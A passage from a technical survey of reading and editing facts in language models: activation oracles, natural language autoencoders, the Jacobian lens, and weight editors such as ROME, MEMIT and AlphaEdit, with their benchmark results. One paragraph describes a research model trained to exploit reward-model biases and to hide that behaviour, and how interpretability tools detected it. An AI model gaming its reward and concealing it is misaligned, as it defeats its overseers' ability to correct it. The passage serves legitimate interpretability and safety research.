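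The test closest to reading a stored fact was PersonaQA. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food, and finetuned models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They ran a finetuned model on a prompt like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. They had trained the oracle only on hidden states from the original model, whose training data did not include these people. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

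These figures are low. When asked directly, the finetuned open models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people, so asking the model is a much better way to learn only a fact such as Maria Silva's favourite food. But the same models scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that recall can depend on the format. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may not encode the facts robustly, in which case even a better oracle would have little to read.

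#### Confidence and blind spots

An oracle will often answer even when the hidden state contains little relevant information, and the wording of its answer doesn't show this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested several ways of attaching a confidence score to each answer, using four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per oracle. The last three columns of the table show how well three of these scores separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

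| Model read | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, 20 candidates | Number the oracle writes | Agreement over 20 answers | Scores of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | .52 | .83 | .94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | .40 | .85 | .94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | .50 | .72 | .92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | .53 | .89 | .96 |

The oracle's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was almost no help in judging whether its answer was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave a score of 100 nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when its answer was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times with random sampling and measuring how often the most common answer came up was much more informative. In one example, the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement across the samples was 75% for the right one and 10%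 for the wrong one.

The oracle was most accurate when Torrielli and colleagues had it score each of the 20 possible words. In free text, almost every wrong answer was something generic, such as "secret" or "password", rather than one of the 20. The oracle could therefore extract more from the hidden states than its free-text answers showed. But scoring requires a list of possible answers, which these methods were supposed to make unnecessary, and a user with such a list could also use a probe. For Qwen3.6-27B, hidden states from a layer three quarters of the way through the model gave almost seven times as many right answers as those from a layer halfway through.

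Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will read can make it less accurate. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon". Among copies trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it in 71%, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it in 35%. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to discuss the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

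Each oracle's blind spot was the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's finetuning in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely again. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example but never helped answer a question. If so, other facts present throughout training might also disappear from the oracle's answers. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, but their results are enough to make an oracle's failure to report a fact weak evidence that the fact is missing.

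### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle to answer questions requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic instead judged a description of a hidden state by whether another model could rebuild the state from it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

Their system has two parts. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives one hidden state $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a second copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector $R(z)$. Training tries to make the average squared error $L$ small, and the researchers report the share of variance recovered:

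$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs this average and 1 for one that makes no errors. If the squared distance from hidden states to the average is 0.5 and to their reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary training, since each description comes with the vector it should produce. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, which training can't adjust by small amounts. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely.

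This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the score improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write what a language model might be processing at the end of each one, then finetuned both parts on these summaries before the reinforcement learning. The score was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the finetuning and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only a little, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on a code hidden in the wording.

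#### Editing the description

The reconstructor turns text into a vector, as REMEDI's learned map does, so the two parts together could both read and write. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends with "grab it". The model normally rhymes this with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the hidden state, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

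$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$$

Subtracting the old reconstruction from the edited one should cancel the errors they share. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found that the model plans the rhyme.

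A vector made from a text full of the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

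The reward rule is a context fact, so this comes close to rewriting a fact by editing a sentence. But without the rule in the prompt, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked, so an edit that only weakened the information about the reward would have a similar effect. Adding a random vector had a smaller effect, which suggests that general disruption did not cause the result, but this doesn't show that the model now expected a penalty for even numbers. Asking for any number would be a better test, because a model that had lost the rule should return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers, while one that expected a penalty should avoid even numbers.

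The reward experiment was also sensitive to the sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. Neither experiment changed a stored fact or measured what happened to unrelated answers, so using the autoencoder to edit facts is mostly untested.

#### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to extract claims from descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a source that did not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

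Deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to details that recur at several neighbouring tokens. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking up facts, because a description is more reliable for a theme, such as the passage being about a landmark in Paris, than for a detail, such as the year the landmark opened.

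A small replication in 2026 had worse results. It used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims. During reinforcement learning, the reconstruction score rose from 0.61 to 0.70, but the share of claims that were true of the passage fell from 21% to 7.6%. A second version, which started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, reached a score of 0.68 with only 0.7% of its claims true.

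A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a true description. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, scored 0.67. The reconstructor might also learn which false claims go with which kinds of text.

The decline in true claims could be specific to a small model with little training data, since Anthropic found no such decline in its own models. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were right, even though its reconstruction score was only 0.61. But this also means users can't tell from the score which of two autoencoders describes the text more accurately.

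### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic returned to the idea behind the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes in how successive layers encode words. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes like those that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues averaged over examples of one relation. The Jacobian lens averages them over 1,000 prompts on all kinds of subjects:

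$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h))$$

The slopes measure how much the final hidden state of token $t'$ changes in response to a small change in the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, where $t'$ is the same token or any later one. The average therefore estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. If $J_l$ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

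For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own lens vector, a row of $W_U J_l$. To swap one concept for another, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

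Here $c$ holds two numbers, which measure how much of each vector the hidden state contains. Multiplying the hidden state by the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives these numbers, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Suppose the vector for "spider" is $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "ant" is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the hidden state is $(3, 1, 5)$. Then $c = (3, 1)$, and the swap changes the hidden state to $(1, 3, 5)$. The third number, which belongs to neither concept, stays the same.

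Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the new vector already contained the new answer, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The intermediate swap took effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, as it should if the model still had to work out the number of legs.

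One swap can also change several answers. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent in response to questions about France. In similar tests with countries, months, animals and number words, the right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

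These swaps make the model answer as if the question were about China, using what it has stored about China, without rewriting any stored fact about France. Swapping "Paris" for "Rome" while the model works out which country the Eiffel Tower is in might produce "Italy", but only for that run.

#### What the lens vectors leave out

The lens vectors account for no more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, so the model has plenty of room to hold the same information elsewhere. In one experiment, the model read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, even though only one of them depended on it. A word can therefore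 appear in the lens without influencing what the model is doing at that moment.

The researchers measured the overall effect by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. They count one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't depend on these vectors, but the results on factual questions were mixed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Recognising an answer may depend less on these vectors than producing one. Trivia questions also often describe a person or place indirectly, so answering them may need an intermediate step like the spider.

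The lens is also limited for reading facts because it returns single tokens. A name that takes several tokens has no entry of its own unless the user extends the method. The lens also doesn't link the words it returns, so a list containing "Tower", "Paris" and "Rome" would not show which city belongs to the tower.

### Telling a reading from a guess

Oracles and verbalizers are language models that store many facts in their own weights. If one of them detects from a hidden state that the text is about the Eiffel Tower, it can add "Paris" from those weights. The answer would be correct but could still reveal nothing about the location the other model associates with the tower. A linear probe has no such store of facts.

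A test can rule out answers from prior knowledge by using facts that were not in the training data of the model that reads the hidden states. PersonaQA does so with invented people, who were absent from the training data of the model the oracle came from. The oracle could still guess some attributes, such as a country from a name. Giving the same oracle the original model's hidden states for the same names would be a useful control, because any remaining accuracy would come from guessing. The secret-word test has a similar control built in. Without the hidden states, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

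The most striking example from the autoencoders is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study, even for general prompts, although the autoencoder's own training text did not include the documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so the name could have come from its own weights once the hidden states indicated the behaviour. Giving this verbalizer hidden states from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the name came from the hidden states or the verbalizer's weights. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, the name would be coming at least partly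 from the weights.

A question can also suggest its own answer, as when an oracle is asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence for this reason. In one investigation, descriptions kept mentioning Russian while Opus 4.6 was reading an English message, well before it replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples with English prompts and untranslated foreign-language replies. This outside evidence is useful, but it confirms a general pattern, not the details of any one description.

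A convincing test would use a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and a reader built from the unedited model. The prompt would mention the tower but neither city. A reader that used its own knowledge would return "Paris", so "Rome" would have to come from the hidden state. The experimenter would also need to read the hidden states for other Paris landmarks, in case the edit had made "Rome" more prominent everywhere. As with a probe, removing the information about Rome from the hidden state should also change the edited model's own answer.

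## Changing a fact in the weights

A permanent editor has to change the weights, unlike REMEDI and the Jacobian lens. Most methods that directly compute such a change are based on the same interpretation of what one weight matrix does.

### A matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP block has two matrices. The first expands the hidden state, typically to four times its length, and a nonlinear function then suppresses many of the resulting numbers. The second turns this longer vector into the update that the block adds to the hidden state. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the block to a memory with one cell for each number in the longer vector. Each cell has a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and a value, a vector that the block adds in proportion to the response. The paper conjectures that the value represents the tokens likely to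 follow the pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the block in much the same way.

Meng and colleagues apply the idea to the second matrix as a whole. They call the long vector that enters it the key, $k$, and the vector that comes out the value, $v = Wk$. The matrix $W$ then stores a set of pairs if multiplying it by each key gives roughly the matching value. When all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a suitable matrix is easy to write down:

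$$W = v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Multiplying this by $k_1$ gives exactly $v_1$, because every other term contains the product of two keys at right angles, which is zero. But the number of keys that are all at right angles to each other can't exceed the number of entries in a key. With more keys than that, some must overlap, and in general $W$ can match the values only approximately. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left $W$ close to the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Language models are not trained on lists of keys and values, so this is a convenient assumption that has to be tested by how well the edits work.

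### ROME

Meng and colleagues named their editor ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, for example, it needs a key that represents the tower and a value that makes the model answer "Rome".

To find the key, the model generates 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens. ROME puts the subject's name after each one, runs the model, and records the vector that enters $W$ at the name's last token. The key is the average:

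$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the name and $x_j$ is one of the random texts. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It looks for a vector $z$ that makes the model say "Rome" when $z$ replaces the MLP block's output at "Tower", by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

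where $P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is "Rome", $p$ is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and $p'$ is "The Eiffel Tower is a". The second term penalises changes to what the model writes after $p'$, so that it goes on describing a tower. The vector with the lowest loss becomes $v_*$. The weights have not changed yet.

The last step looks for a new matrix $W'$ that gives exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ while adding as little squared error as possible on the pairs already stored. This problem has an exact solution:

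$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ confirms that the edit works: the fraction becomes $v_* - Wk_*$, and adding this to $Wk_*$ leaves $v_*$.

The matrix $C$ limits how much the update changes other facts. It equals $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are the stored keys, so it records how heavily the keys use each direction. Up to a constant factor that cancels in the formula, it is the uncentred covariance of the keys. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ shrinks it more in directions that many keys share than in unusual ones, so the update responds mainly to what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower's key from ordinary keys.

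The change to $W$ is rank one, meaning that it is one column vector times one row vector, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how an inspector can use this property to find the layer edited with ROME, and can use the edited matrix to identify which relation the edit concerned.

### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to follow the calculation. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The tower's key is $k_* = (1, 0)$, and the value for Rome is $v_* = (0, 1)$. Then $v_* - Wk_* = (-1, 1)$, the denominator is 1, and

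$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's key now gives $(0, 1)$, as intended. But suppose another Paris landmark has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edit changes its value from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. Its key has a cosine of 0.8 with the tower's key, so its value moves by 80% of the change made to the tower's value.

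A different $C$ would reduce this leak. If the sample behind $C$ also contains the neighbour's key $n$, making $C$ the identity plus $nn^{\top}$, the neighbour's value becomes about $(0.21, 1.19)$. If the sample contains that key a hundred times, the value is $(0.78, 0.62)$, which is almost unchanged. ROME can therefore protect a neighbour only to the extent that similar keys are common in the Wikipedia sample, and one landmark contributes very little to a sample drawn from all kinds of text.

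### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys into the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the new values into $M_1$, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. The solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

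where $R$ is the gap between the values wanted and the values that $W$ gives now. $C_0$ has the same role as $C$ in ROME, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the old facts count. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT have the same goals, but ROME sets the new value exactly while MEMIT only makes the error small. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT's update gives the tower's key a value of $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between Paris and Rome. A smaller $C_0$ moves this value closer to Rome but also changes the neighbour's value more.

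MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, since small changes to many matrices seem to do less harm than a large change to one. Causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current layer 8 state and this target. It runs the model again, edits layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap, and continues up to layer 8, which closes the rest. If each edit has the intended effect, all six layers contribute equally. MEMIT reruns the model between edits because each edit changes the keys in the layers above it.

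### AlphaEdit

MEMIT weighs old facts against new ones. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, instead confines the update to directions that the old keys don't use. In the example, the only direction at right angles to the neighbour's key $(0.8, 0.6)$ is that of $(0.6, -0.8)$. An update that responds only to this direction leaves the neighbour's value alone. The one that also gives the tower's key its new value produces

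$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac{4}{3}\\[2pt]1&-\tfrac{1}{3}\end{pmatrix}$$

This is also the matrix that ROME approaches when the neighbour's key counts more and more in $C$.

| | Before the edit | ROME, $C$ = identity | Neighbour protected exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the edited key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Value for the neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
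| Value for a third key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| Size of the update | | 1.41 | 2.36 |

The protected edit meets both requirements, but it needs a larger update because it can act only on the part of the tower's key that the neighbour doesn't share. The increase matches Huang and colleagues' bound on what a limited weight change can do. For a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the tower, the size of the update would be about 10.

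Protecting one fact can damage another that wasn't listed for protection. The third key in the table is at right angles to the tower's key, so ROME left its value unchanged, but the protected edit changes that value more than ROME changed the neighbour's. The example exaggerates this effect because its two-dimensional keys leave only one direction for the edit, while real keys have thousands of entries.

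This is a simplified version with a hard constraint, and the real AlphaEdit is softer in two ways. It takes keys from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts, many more than a key has entries, so there may be no direction that all of them leave completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which measure how heavily the sampled keys use each direction, and treat any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. A matrix $P$ removes everything else from the update. The method then minimises

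$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $V_1$ holds the new values and $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The first term asks for the new answers, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

Because of the second term, an edit can store the new fact only partially. In the example, with the neighbour protected, the edit would cover only 26% of the distance from Paris to Rome. The term matters less when keys are longer, and in practice AlphaEdit's edits usually succeed.

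Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the model's output for the preserved facts unchanged. The proof applies to keys that $P$ removes completely. With the eigenvalue threshold, the result holds only approximately for the sampled facts, and the proof doesn't cover facts outside the sample. The model's output about a landmark could still change if the landmark's key has an unusual component of its own.

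### Editors that learn the change

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their updates from a formula. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains small networks to produce the update. Ordinary finetuning on "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" yields a gradient for each weight matrix, which shows how to change the weights to make "Rome" more likely. Applying the gradient directly tends to overfit to that one sentence, so MEND's networks adjust it first. A network that processed every entry of a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns would be enormous. But for one token, the gradient is always a column vector times a row vector, so MEND's networks need to read and adjust only those two vectors. They are trained on many example edits so that the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question and keeps the same predictions on an unrelated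 input. For a model with over ten billion parameters, this training takes less than a day on one GPU.

MEND is tied to the model it was trained on. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), it works less well as edits move the weights further from the originals, and eventually stops working. A later method of this kind, MALMEN, can insert thousands of facts at once. *PropMEND* (2025) extends MEND by changing its training losses to help edits carry over to related knowledge.

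### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested single edits to GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 false facts from CounterFact. The scores for direct and rephrased prompts use the efficacy measure from REMEDI's tests. A neighbour counts as preserved if the old object is still more probable than the new one. KE (Knowledge Editor) is an earlier method that also learns to predict weight changes.

| Method, one edit at a time | Direct prompt | Rephrased prompt | Neighbours preserved |
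|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method except ROME did badly on rephrased prompts or on neighbours. In one extreme case, MEND trained on CounterFact handled almost every rephrasing but also gave the new answer for nearly all the neighbours. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.1 on rephrased prompts.

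The scores for rephrased prompts don't show that ROME had a weaker effect on them. On average, ROME made the new object 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on direct prompts, but 62.7 points more probable on rephrased prompts.

In one example, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model edited with ROME wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. The model edited with MEND wrote that Curie discovered the neutron with another physicist, and it described Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the limited finetuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

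ROME failed when Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 true facts into GPT-J one after another. The facts came from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and the researchers scored the model by the share of questions for which its top answer was right.

| Method, 10,000 edits | Direct question | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
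| Finetuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

GPT-J got only 27% of the unrelated facts right before the edits and 26.6% after MEMIT's edits, so hardly any were lost. After ROME's edits, it got almost none of them right, and it answered fewer of the edited questions correctly than it had before the edits.

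Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits, 100 at a time, so that each batch acted on weights that earlier batches had already changed.

| Method, 2,000 edits | GPT-J: direct | GPT-J: rephrased | GPT-J: neighbours | Llama 3 8B: direct | Llama 3 8B: rephrased | Llama 3 8B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
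| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

These scores compare two objects, so a model that chose between them at random would score about 50 on every measure. ROME came close to that on both models, and MEMIT was not far above it on Llama 3. AlphaEdit did much better, but its neighbourhood score on Llama 3 was still more than 20 points below the unedited model's, so its proof evidently doesn't protect all the facts that matter.

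#### How far the scores can be trusted

A neighbourhood score can miss a lot of damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, note that a neighbour passes as long as the old object remains more probable than the new one. If an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome also made the model place the Arc de Triomphe in Berlin, the Arc would still pass as long as "Paris" remained more probable than "Rome".

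Scores that require the right answer have the opposite problem. The unedited Llama 3 gave answers consistent with the dataset to only about a third of 2,000 questions that zsRE uses to check unrelated facts, and even those answers almost never matched the dataset's exact wording. The existing scores also changed only slightly when Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the MEMIT setting that controls how strongly the editor protects old facts. They propose directly comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, which doesn't require a right answer.

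Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments with the original code. After 2,000 edits, their scores for direct prompts, rephrased prompts and neighbours were close to the published ones on all three original models. But the edited models often wrote incoherent text, and on Llama 3 its similarity to reference texts was 3.4, compared with the 32.4 that Fang and colleagues reported. Part of the gap came from a fault in the code that generates text, since the unedited model also scored far below its published value. Replacing that code brought the unedited model close to the published value, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.

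On newer models, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of direct prompts with Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% with Gemma-2-2B. The calculation of $v_*$ assumes that each MLP block's output is added to the hidden state unchanged, but Gemma 2 rescales the output first, so the edit may not add the intended value. AlphaEdit also scored about 49% on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored 46%. A working unedited model should strongly prefer the true objects, as the other models did, so the test itself probably failed on Phi-3 and its result is little evidence about AlphaEdit. In longer runs, AlphaEdit's scores fell on every model by 5,000 edits.

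### Whether causal tracing finds the right layer

Meng and colleagues saw ROME's success as evidence that facts are stored where causal tracing had suggested. When they also tried editing at other layers and tokens, edits carried over to rephrased prompts best, on average, at the subject's last token and around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to the layers they had identified with causal tracing.

An average over many facts can hide what happens for each of them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's lost probability each layer's MLP output could restore, using a window of five layers. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

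$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false object. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go. If facts sit where causal tracing finds them, an edit should work best at the layers with the strongest effect for that particular fact.

The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still succeeded. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained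 94.8%.

Tracing could add little to these results because ROME almost always works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, the small remaining differences may be mostly noise, which no measure of location could predict well. Much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at the last layer.

Hase and colleagues ran further tests that partly answer this objection. They tried ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning on four other tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gave when noise obscured the subject, and making the model give the true answer despite the noise. Across these tests and the original one, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for the tracing effect to explain, but adding it explained at most another 3.2%. It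 helped most when the model had to give the true answer despite the noise, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with scores for rephrased prompts and neighbours.

Causal tracing still has some use despite this finding. Hase and colleagues accept that it identified the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. They suggest that tracing finds where a hidden state carries the fact while the model runs, whereas an editor needs a place where a change will alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. They call it surprising that editing works at so many layers, since swapping a transformer's layers usually does it great harm. They also limit their conclusion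 to short English prompts and to models no larger than GPT-J.

ROME can reliably change a model's answer, but this doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the matrix it changed. The model may still store "Paris" elsewhere, while the edit overrides it with "Rome" at a layer the answer has to pass through. That would fit the finding that a single mask can restore the original answers after many different edits. It would also mean that a tool reading facts from the layer where an edit works might not find the original.

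### The missing relation

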